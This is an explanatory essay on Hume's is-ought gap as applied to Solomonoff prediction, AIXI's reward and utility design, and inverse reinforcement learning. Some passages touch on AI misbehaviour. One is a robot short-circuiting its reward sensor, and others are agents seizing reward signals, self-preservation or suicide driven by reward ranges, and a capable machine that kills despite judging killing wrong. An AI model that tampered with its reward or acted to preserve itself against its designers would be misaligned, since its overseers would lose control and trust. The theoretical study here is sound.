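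The exception also covers a counterexample that George Mavrodes proposed in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "the nurse cannot save the patient" entails "it is not the case that the nurse ought to save the patient". *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (Vranas 2010) objects to an earlier version of the theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concludes that Hume's Law is false. Russell's theorem allows both inferences, so facts about what is possible can settle some questions about what people ought to do. But the conclusions hold whichever worlds are superb, so they can't favour one of two verdicts that a jury is free to return.

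### Deduction and evidence

Russell also proves that, with similar exceptions, statements about the past don't entail statements about the future, and statements about particular things don't entail generalisations. A record of past rain therefore doesn't entail that it will rain tomorrow, yet M can forecast rain very well. It uses a prior and Bayes' rule, which don't require the record to entail the forecast.

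So the theorem can't show that evidence has no bearing on moral claims. Pigden adds that it doesn't support the view that values aren't facts, since nobody draws that conclusion about the future. A moral realist, someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, can accept the theorem and look for another kind of evidence. *In defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the theorem leaves realists with inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it best explains what we already know.

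But tomorrow's weather will eventually appear in the record, and programs that predicted it badly will lose weight. By contrast, two hypotheses that agree about every event and disagree only about which worlds are superb will keep the same relative weights whatever the record shows, like the Sun-centred and Earth-centred programs. Evidence can favour one moral hypothesis over another only if moral facts affect what people observe, or if some further premise connects moral facts to observations.

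### Would moral facts save any bits?

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, argues that moral facts seem to have no effect on what people observe. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and sees at once that it is wrong. Both judgements are immediate and depend on what the observer already believes.

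Harman argues that we explain the two thoughts differently. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that there really was a proton, which caused the trail. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need the children, the petrol, the cat and the passer-by's moral sensibility. Whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant. A moral principle may explain why the act was wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain why anyone thought so.

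Harman wrote about explanation and did not make the following translation into code lengths. Suppose a 300-bit program describes some acts and a witness's psychology, and predicts the witness's moral judgements as well as any program can. A second program adds 40 bits that specify which of the acts are really wrong. Those bits don't improve any forecast, so the second program has 2^(-40), or about a trillionth, of the first one's weight. A rule for how protons move does save bits, because a program that includes it doesn't have to store every vapour trail separately.

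Mathematics also passes this test. Nobody can see the number 12, but Harman points out that scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, which gives it indirect support. In terms of code length, a program that predicts the planets' motions is short partly because it uses arithmetic.

The translation is only approximate. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter reconstructs the principle behind Harman's argument: we lose our justification for believing in a kind of fact if we have good reason to think it is neither part of our evidence nor part of the best explanation of that evidence. Simplicity is only one of the things that make an explanation good. Another is how much understanding it gives, which code length doesn't measure.

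### Hitler, slavery and the cat

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain some events. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes his test, which holds that if a fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened without it. By this test, several moral facts look relevant. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the murder of Europe's Jews. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, the passer-by would not have thought they were.

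The last example works because an act can't change from wrong to acceptable unless something else about it changes too. To imagine that the children weren't acting wrongly, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat. The result also depends on the observer, because someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is misbehaving would have condemned them anyway. The wrongness of the act doesn't explain that person's judgement.

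Harman could object that the comparison should instead keep the fire, the cat and the children's motives exactly as they were and suppose only that the act was not wrong. The passer-by would then have made the same judgement. Sturgeon grants this but argues that the same is true in physics. If physicists were badly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, a physicist who saw the same trail would still have thought, "There goes a proton."

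Code length suggests a difference between protons and wrongness. If we remove protons from a program but keep their trails, the program needs another way to produce them, which probably takes more bits. If we remove wrongness but keep the burning cat and the passer-by's psychology, the program needs nothing in its place. Schechter similarly argues that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain what he did, and that the suffering slavery caused explains the opposition to it. Sturgeon would have to show that moral facts are indispensable, because an explanation without them is simpler.

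Sturgeon has a better case if many people respond to the same complicated pattern. Suppose 1,000 abolitionists object to a mixture of suffering, domination and broken families that takes 50 bits to specify. Specifying it separately for each person would take 50,000 bits. A program that specifies it once and refers back to it needs only 50 bits, plus a few for each reference. If badness is that mixture, a short program for the history of abolition includes badness.

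Schechter agrees that this kind of view can answer Harman. If rightness is just the satisfaction of preferences, say, it needn't explain anything that preferences don't. Harman similarly notes that we can have evidence about the average American even though the average American never causes anything. But the program would be the same whether we called the mixture "badness" or "what abolitionists object to". Choosing the first name requires a view about what badness is, and the record of people's reactions doesn't supply it. Sinclair (2011), in *The explanationist argument for moral realism*, argues more generally that moral realism doesn't follow even if some moral explanations are good.

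If moral facts improved forecasts, we might expect to learn about the world by moral reasoning. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, imagine a student who believes that it is never wrong to do what maximises total well-being, and that it is always wrong to kill an innocent child. The student concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises total well-being. The conclusion follows, but it sounds like a joke, because nobody should learn about the effects of killing this way. The student ought to doubt a premise instead. This doesn't refute Sturgeon, since we call slavery bad partly because we already know how much suffering it caused, but it suggests that the facts about suffering support the forecast.

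But if Sturgeon is right and the best programs for human history need moral facts, anyone who trusted M would have a reason to believe that slavery was bad. Prediction would then have led to a moral truth, but they would still need a motive to act on it. A slave trader could use the same fact to predict which ports would resist most strongly and send the ships elsewhere.

### Reasons that come from having to choose

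Some realists accept that moral facts explain no observations but defend them on other grounds. Enoch, in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, argues that normative truths are indispensable to deliberation, and that this is as good a reason to believe in them as indispensability to explanation would be. Someone who agonises over whether to leave a job to care for a parent, for example, assumes that the question has an answer. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, extends the argument to inquiry, claiming that creatures like us need to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully.

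A critic can reply that an assumption may be indispensable and still false. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming a kind of free will that doesn't exist. Even if Enoch is right, the argument doesn't derive moral facts from prediction. The reason to believe in them comes from having to choose, and M only makes forecasts. The argument also doesn't tell the person with the ailing parent which choice is right.

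### Would a sufficiently able reasoner find moral truths?

Realists can also compare ethics with pure mathematics, where people discover truths by reasoning rather than observation. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, applies this comparison to artificial intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The essay argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know many truths about mathematics and about what is possible, that if it could discover those it could also discover moral truths, and that it would act on them if it were fully rational.

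The essay's main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He makes no error of fact, and a predictor could forecast every choice he makes. Yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, we can use reason to criticize what someone wants as well as what they believe, which Hume denied.

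One commenter on the essay replies that mathematics depends on axioms. Euclid's claim about parallel lines seemed obvious for centuries, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An intelligent being might likewise reason well from moral axioms that we would reject. The realist can answer that some axioms, such as the badness of agony, are much harder to doubt than Euclid's. But M's forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept them.

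If the realists are right, a predictor could still be useful to them. If long and careful reflection tends to lead people to moral truths, a forecast of what moral philosophers will agree on in a thousand years would be evidence about those truths. But anyone who used the forecast this way would need to believe that the philosophers' methods are reliable, because the forecast's accuracy shows only that they will agree.

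### Understanding without motivation

Knowing a moral truth may not be enough to make someone act on it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

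People do sometimes change their goals after reflection. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Alternatively, humans and machines may differ in this respect.

A different argument for the moral machine relies on internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If internalism is true and there are knowable moral truths, a sufficiently able reasoner would know them and be motivated by them. Dung notes that these premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent favoured the opposite view.

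Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but have no inclination to follow it. An internalist can accept that such a professor exists and say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism implies that this machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but it doesn't rule out such a machine.

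This reply shows that an agent can understand morality without being motivated to act on it. It doesn't show how often that would happen, and Dung leaves open whether a machine could acquire very broad abilities no matter what goal it pursues. M has no goals, so an agent built from it, such as AIXI, has to get its goal from somewhere else.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a problem that doesn't depend on motivation. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that another community has a word much like "ought" that refers to a different property, "ought-twin", and that we know we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide which to follow. We ought to follow "ought", but we also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin". The choice between the universal machines U and V raised a similar problem,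 since each machine's probabilities favoured using that machine.

One could object that knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do, so no question remains. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is another fact about the two properties, there is also a "settling-twin", and the question returns. If settling means forming an intention, it ends the deliberation but adds no further knowledge.

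## Where do values enter the definition of AIXI?

To turn M into an agent, Hutter had to add actions for it to choose between and something for it to pursue.

### The formula from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. The agent lives for m steps. At step k it takes an action a_k and then receives a percept, written o_k r_k for its observation and reward. If we write the innermost sum separately as W, the formula for the next action is

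a_k = arg max over a_k, Σ over o_k r_k, ..., max over a_m, Σ over o_m r_m, of [r_k + ... + r_m] × W

W = Σ 2^(-|q|) over all programs q for which U(q, a_1 ... a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m.

Here "arg max" means the action with the highest value, Σ means a sum, and U is the universal machine. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts.

W contains all of AIXI's beliefs. For one possible history, from step 1 to step m, it adds up the weights of the programs that would print that history's percepts in response to its actions. It works like M, except that the programs also take the agent's actions as input. A program that would have printed different percepts from those seen so far adds nothing to any future W, which is how AIXI learns. Dividing W by the weight of the history so far would give a conditional probability, but the divisor is the same for every available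 action, so it can't affect which is best.

The total in square brackets is a value. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them. Rewards appear in both parts of the formula. In W, a reward is a number that a program must predict, like the colour of a pixel, and a program that predicts it wrongly is eliminated. In the brackets, the same number adds to the total that the agent tries to maximise. A spectator could use W to forecast the rewards without wanting them.

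The outer part of the formula multiplies each total by its weight, adds up the results over the possible percepts, and picks the best action. The sums and maximums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a walker earns 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. A walker who sees the weather first can earn 1 on either kind of day, but one who has to choose first averages 0.5 with either choice. The order of the operations therefore describes what the agent will know at each step, which is a matter of belief. Using the average to compare actions is a value choice, since it determines how the agent treats risk.

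Setting the last step, m, is also a value choice, because AIXI ignores everything that happens after it. Hutter lets the designer fix any large finite lifetime.

### The same beliefs with the opposite goal

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. Environment 1 is 10 bits long and pays 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Environment 2 is 13 bits long and pays the reverse. (The lengths are invented.) Their weights are 2^(-10) and 2^(-13), a ratio of eight to one, so AIXI's beliefs are 8/9 and 1/9. The expected rewards are

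left: 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9

right: 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 1 = 1/9.

AIXI goes left. If we replace "maximise reward" with "minimise reward", the agent goes right. The programs and their weights haven't changed, and both agents make the same forecast for each action.

In this case they even learn the same thing. If environment 1 is the real one, the maximiser goes left and receives 1, while the minimiser goes right and receives 0. Either percept rules out environment 2. Over more steps the two agents would usually receive different percepts, but given the same history they would always make the same predictions about each action's results.

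A different universal machine could also make the maximiser go right, by making environment 2 the shorter program. That would change the agent's beliefs, which the next percept could correct. No percept can correct the change from maximising to minimising, because both agents predict the percepts equally well. Hutter gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for winning and -1 for losing. If the designer swaps the two numbers, the agent will use the same knowledge of chess to lose.

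### Armstrong's argument for orthogonality

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI to support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Armstrong compares the thesis to Hume's broader view that reason and morality are independent. A designer can create a reward signal for any measurable goal by rewarding the agent when the world meets that goal. Armstrong takes AIXI to be the best possible reward maximiser in theory, and it works with any reward signal. So, at least in theory, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

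Armstrong's orthogonality thesis doesn't cover goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes twenty years to check.

AIXI is incomputable, so this doesn't yet show that such agents could exist in our world. Armstrong therefore imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a practical agent with the same goal. If it can succeed, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible in the real world. Anyone who rejects the thesis must say that, for some goal, both this designer and a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail.

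This is a lot to claim, but an opponent disputes precisely that the designer would succeed. Armstrong acknowledges that all these failures follow from a single claim, that no efficient real-world agent can have the goal in question. The thought experiment therefore adds little evidence against that claim, though it shows how much its defenders must explain.

The argument also depends on Armstrong's definition of "intelligent" as effective at achieving goals in varied situations. An earlier draft of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*, repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. On this definition, the agent that minimises reward is as intelligent as the one that maximises it. A moral realist who thinks it irrational to ignore agony on future Tuesdays can accept this and still hold that an agent may be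 highly effective without being fully rational. Armstrong deliberately leaves moral realism aside. AIXI is a strong counterexample to the idea that skill at prediction and planning must bring good goals, but it doesn't settle whether some goals are irrational.

### What else the designer chooses

Someone has to decide what earns a reward. For a robot controlled by AIXI, Hutter suggests basing the reward partly on the robot's battery level and the condition of its body, and partly on rewards and punishments from its teachers. The designer must then decide how much a full battery counts compared with a teacher's approval.

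The horizon can change which action AIXI chooses even when the rewards and beliefs stay the same. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and going right gives nothing now and 0.6 at every later step. With two steps remaining, the totals are 1 and 0.6, so AIXI goes left. With three, they are 1 and 1.2, so it goes right.

An agent with no fixed lifetime usually discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.5, going right is worth 0.6, and the agent goes left. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, going right is worth 5.4. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the trade-off between earlier and later rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed end.

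Maximising an expectation is a further choice. AIXI prefers a 50 per cent chance of a reward of 1 to a guaranteed reward of 0.4, because the gamble's expected reward is 0.5. An agent that judged each action by its worst outcome would take the 0.4, even if it assigned the same probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter derived the rule of maximising expected reward from requirements for consistent betting, but those requirements are themselves norms. AIXI also adds rewards together, so it is indifferent between receiving 0.5 twice and receiving 1 followed by 0, and a designer who prefers steady rewards needs a different rule.

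The one-line formula contains another value choice. W counts only programs that print a percept at every step up to m, so the total excludes the rewards of any history that ends early. In one version of an example from *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. No history that begins with α reaches step m, so the formula assigns α a value of 0 and the agent chooses β, even though α gives more reward.

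A recursive version of the formula counts each reward when it arrives, so α has a value of 1 and the agent chooses it. Leike and Hutter prefer this version mainly because an ordinary computer can approximate a nearly optimal agent of this kind in the limit, even when the horizon is infinite. If histories can't end, the two versions agree.

### The missing probability as death

As with M, some of AIXI's programs stop printing, and no percept receives their share of the probability. AIXI therefore has to allow for histories that end. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. AIXI chooses each new action in response to a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again.

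They prove that a reward maximiser treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. If we add such a state to the environment and give it the missing probability, every new term in the expected total is a probability multiplied by 0, so the total doesn't change. Nobody had to choose 0 as the value of death, because it follows from adding up rewards and adding nothing once they stop.

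Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten steps left. It can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.3 at each step, or jump off a cliff, which ends the history immediately. Rewards can range from 0 to 1.

staying: 10 × 0.3 = 3

jumping: 0

The agent stays. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from -1 to 0.

staying: 10 × (-0.7) = -7

jumping: 0

The same agent now jumps, with the same beliefs about what staying and jumping would bring.

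Subtracting a constant from every reward is usually harmless. If every history lasted ten steps, subtracting 1 would reduce every total by 10 and leave their order unchanged. Here it reduces the total for staying by 10 but leaves the total for jumping at 0, because a history that has ended has no rewards to reduce. The designer could keep the original order by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward from 0 to -1 per step. Jumping would then be worth -10, and the agent would stay.

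Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as another action has a positive expected total reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain, immediate death whenever it can. They conclude that the range of rewards, in a sense, determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

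The missing probability involves both belief and value. It enters the formula through the programs, as the agent's beliefs do, but the agent acts as if it belonged to an outcome worth 0. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the numbers the designer chose for the other rewards.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one adds a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 steps those odds are about 1 to 194, and AIXI estimates the chance of dying at the next step at about 0.05 per cent, even if the true chance is still 10 per cent. The only evidence for the risky hypothesis would be AIXI's own death, which it can't learn from.

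Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero along the history it actually experiences. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has never jumped off a cliff, for example, it can go on expecting the jump to be fatal, so negative rewards could still lead it to jump.

A false belief could also lead AIXI to kill itself. Hutter suggests that it would probably do so if its upbringing led it to expect heaven, meaning the highest possible reward forever. That agent would be wrong about what follows death, whereas the agent with negative rewards could kill itself without holding any false belief.

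### The missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop printing because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which need not correspond to anything that would destroy a robot. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that the agent doesn't know what will happen if one of the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions is right.

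On this reading, a semimeasure represents a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Suppose the only possible rewards on the last step are 0.4 and 1. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 and probability 0.3 to a reward of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. The true probability of receiving 1 could then be between 0.5 and 0.7, and the expected reward between 0.7 and 0.82.

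The Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to one, picks the lowest of these expectations. When rewards are never negative, we can calculate it by taking each threshold b from 0 upwards, finding the probability that the reward is at least b, and measuring the area under the resulting graph. Every possible reward is at least 0.4, so the probability is 1 for thresholds up to 0.4. For thresholds from there to 1, it is 0.5. The area is

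0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If we had treated the missing probability as death, the value would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.62. The two readings agree if 0 is also a possible reward, because the missing probability then goes to a reward of 0 in the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals the value from the recursive formula whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. We can therefore describe AIXI with the usual rewards as an agent for which death is worth 0, or as one that assumes the worst about the probability its hypotheses leave unassigned.

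One of their examples shows how the readings can differ. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on.

Always choosing action 1, the safe action, is worth 1. For an agent that treats the missing probability as death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so it chooses action 1. For an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest possible reward, 1, at every remaining step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so this agent chooses action 2. The two agents have the same semimeasure and rewards but choose differently. If the designer added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the second agent would also choose action 1, even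 if no program in its beliefs ever predicted a reward of 0.

The Choquet integral also prevents the reversal at the cliff. With rewards from -1 to 0, the worst possible total after the jump is -10, from ten rewards of -1. Staying is worth -7, so the agent stays, as it did before the subtraction.

Assuming the worst is still a value choice, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. In the example with rewards of 0.4 and 1, an optimist could value the action at 0.82. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, as Solomonoff did, would give 0.775. If the alternative were a certain reward of 0.75, the pessimist would take it, while the optimist and the rescaling agent would choose the action. The optimist and the pessimist respond differently to the same incomplete forecast, whereas rescaling changes the forecast itself.

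The Choquet integral also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it can also approximate the resulting value from below. This isn't generally possible under the death reading when some rewards are negative. The advantage makes the Choquet integral easier to study, but it isn't a reason to think an agent ought to be pessimistic.

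### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that can value histories in many ways other than by total reward. A utility function gives a number to each possible history, including those that end, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The agent's beliefs are still a universal mixture of programs, but its percepts no longer need to include a reward. One attraction is that an agent has less reason to seize control of a reward signal if it isn't trying to maximize reward.

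On the death reading, the designer can assign utilities directly to histories that end. For example, a designer who wants a delivery robot to switch itself off after its last parcel could give the highest utility to histories that end there, and a lower utility to those in which the robot carries on. The Choquet integral can't represent this preference, because it never gives an ended history more value than its worst possible continuation.

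A utility function can also encode a moral rule. The draft of Armstrong's paper notes that many moral systems based on duties are equivalent to a utility function that equals 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. If AIXI's lifetime is finite, a designer could replace its reward total with such a function. But someone would have to specify which decisions are correct, and the sum over programs doesn't supply that normative assumption.

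Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. In their example of a function that breaks this rule, an agent can take a certain action at any step, and it earns 1 - 1/t if it first does so at step t. It earns nothing else, and it doesn't discount the future. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns 0. The agent knows exactly what every plan would earn, so better predictions wouldn't help it choose.

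## Can a preference for simplicity recover values from behaviour?

A designer who gives AIXI a goal has to write down a reward or utility function, and few people could do that for everything they care about. A machine could instead watch people and infer what they want, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Solomonoff's predictor could learn to forecast a person's choices very accurately, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference publication 2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simplicity, such as the predictor's preference for short programs, can't pick out the values behind those choices. They describe their result as an instance of Hume's is–ought problem.

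### Wants and ways of choosing

Suppose a dieter writes "no cake today" in her diary every morning and eats cake every evening. She may want to lose weight but give in to temptation, or she may want the cake and just enjoy making plans. Each explanation combines a reward function with a planner. The reward function represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it represents how she pursues what she wants, including her biases and mistakes.

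Let π be her policy, meaning the action she takes in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R are a compatible pair if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely and can therefore predict everything the person does. All compatible pairs produce the same behaviour, so watching her for longer can't help the observer choose between them.

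Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which choices are best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of her preferences also stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, more environments don't necessarily help, because the observer can explain whatever she does in them with a new planner.

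### Any reward fits any behaviour

The paper's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. For example, if R rewards only stamp collecting, the planner "whatever you want, write in the diary every morning and eat cake every evening" still produces the dieter's behaviour, as it does for any other reward function. Conversely, for any planner that can produce her behaviour, there is at least one reward function that makes it do so.

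Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and nobody would believe that the dieter only wants stamps. But to call an explanation unlikely, the observer needs prior probabilities for planners as well as for rewards. Suppose the dieter is equally likely to want to be slim or to want cake, and that she eats the cake unless she both wants to be slim and has a strong will. If the prior probability of a weak will is 80 per cent, seeing her eat cake lowers the probability that she wants to be slim from 50 to about 44 per cent. If that prior is 10 per cent, the probability falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. Watching her eat cake on more evenings would change neither figure, because a weak-willed dieter who wants to be slim and one who wants cake would both eat it every time.

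In the paper's comparison with Hume, the "ought" is the person's reward function and the "is" is her behaviour. But "she wants to be slim" is usually a descriptive claim about her psychology, and one could accept it without thinking that she ought to be slim. The observer makes a normative claim when he or she calls eating the cake a mistake, because that requires a standard for how someone with her wants ought to choose. Helping her to lose weight requires a further practical norm about whose wants to serve.

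### The cost of not knowing

Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have obtained and what it does obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about agents whose reward signal may be wrong, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one of that paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The true reward for standing there may be low. But if any distortion is possible, the reading from baking cakes may be the false one instead.

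Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between showering and baking. On one hypothesis, each hour in the shower is truly worth 1 and each hour of baking 0. On the other, both the values and the sensor's distortion are reversed, so its readings are the same. If the robot spends seven hours in the shower, it earns 7 on the first hypothesis and 3 on the second. It could have earned 10 on either, so its regret is 3 on the first and 7 on the second. However it divides the time, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is at least half of the worst possible regret.

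The general proof also pairs each reward function with its reverse. If every reward function is possible, then every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret on some reward function. A helper who can't rule out any of the dieter's possible reward functions is in the same position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for smaller sets that still contain enough reward functions. In its simplest example, each function gives reward for being in one of two states, and no policy has a better worst case than alternating between them.

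These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that a helper will usually do badly. If the reversed reward is very improbable, the expected regret may be small. But a helper who confidently pursues the exact reverse of the true reward will suffer the full regret, not half of it.

### Three short explanations for eating cake

An observer might hope to rule out the stamp collector by preferring explanations with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that short programs can produce. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some absurd explanations are very short once one has a program for the behaviour. They construct three:

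- The dieter is indifferent to everything. Her reward function is 0 for every action, and her planner ignores it and produces π.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for writing in the diary each morning and eating cake each evening, and 0 for anything else. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is -1 for everything she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

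All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one it believed. If she is indifferent, nothing the helper does matters to her. If she is perfectly rational, the helper should leave her alone or fetch the cake. If she is anti-rational, almost any interference is an improvement.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy is 1,000,000 bits long. (All lengths here are invented.) To write the indifferent explanation, we add a reward of 0 and an instruction to ignore the reward, which might take 30 bits. In the perfectly rational explanation, the reward function runs the policy program and returns 1 if an action matches its output and 0 otherwise. Together with the planner, this might add 60 bits. The anti-rational explanation also needs two minus signs.

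No compatible pair can be much shorter than this. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, and the instruction to do that might take 20 bits. If some compatible pair were shorter than 999,980 bits, adding this instruction would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits, which we have assumed is impossible. The indifferent explanation is therefore at most 50 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

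The argument needs a programming language in which these constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if converting any compatible pair into one of the absurd ones, or reversing its signs, adds at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. They prove that in such a language the three absurd pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. They acknowledge that the result fails in other languages. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the dieter is the single symbol 0, just as the universal machine V had a one-bit code for a favoured string, but the designer would first have to decide which explanation was sensible.

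### Does a sensible explanation take more bits?

An explanation within 50 bits of the shortest pair isn't necessarily the most probable, because under Solomonoff's weighting 50 extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of about 10^15. To conclude that simplicity favours the absurd explanations, one must also show that the sensible one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, because nobody has formally defined "sensible", or "reasonable" as they call it.

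One of their arguments is that a sensible explanation contains detailed information about mistakes. We can use the dieter's sensible pair to calculate how far each choice falls short of what she wants, which might be not at all for a slice of birthday cake and a lot for a fourth slice on an ordinary day. Under the absurd pairs, this shortfall is the same for every choice. Real biases are complicated. In a 2004 experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account would have to specify why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person.

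Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't contain this information, because people who agree about what someone did still disagree about which parts were irrational. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known set of gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of irrationality depend on the judge's culture and mood, specifying one judgement takes extra bits that aren't in the behaviour. A final argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for centuries for a simple way to make these judgements without finding one.

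A critic can reply that complexity alone doesn't count against the sensible explanation. The laws of physics are complicated too, but they may well be part of the shortest program for the data. If the dieter's brain contains something like wants and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may work by applying that biased method to those wants. The sensible pair would then be about 1,000,000 bits long. The absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they contain the whole policy program, so a preference for simplicity would favour the right answer.

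The evidence doesn't settle this. Disagreement between judges shows that people lack a shared, precise standard, but it is weaker evidence about how the shortest program for a brain is organised. That program also might not divide neatly into wants and planning. It might have a dozen interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct.

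### Reversing the signs

The sign-reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Let (p, R) be the sensible pair, and let -p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Two minus signs cancel, so

-p(-R) = p(R) = π.

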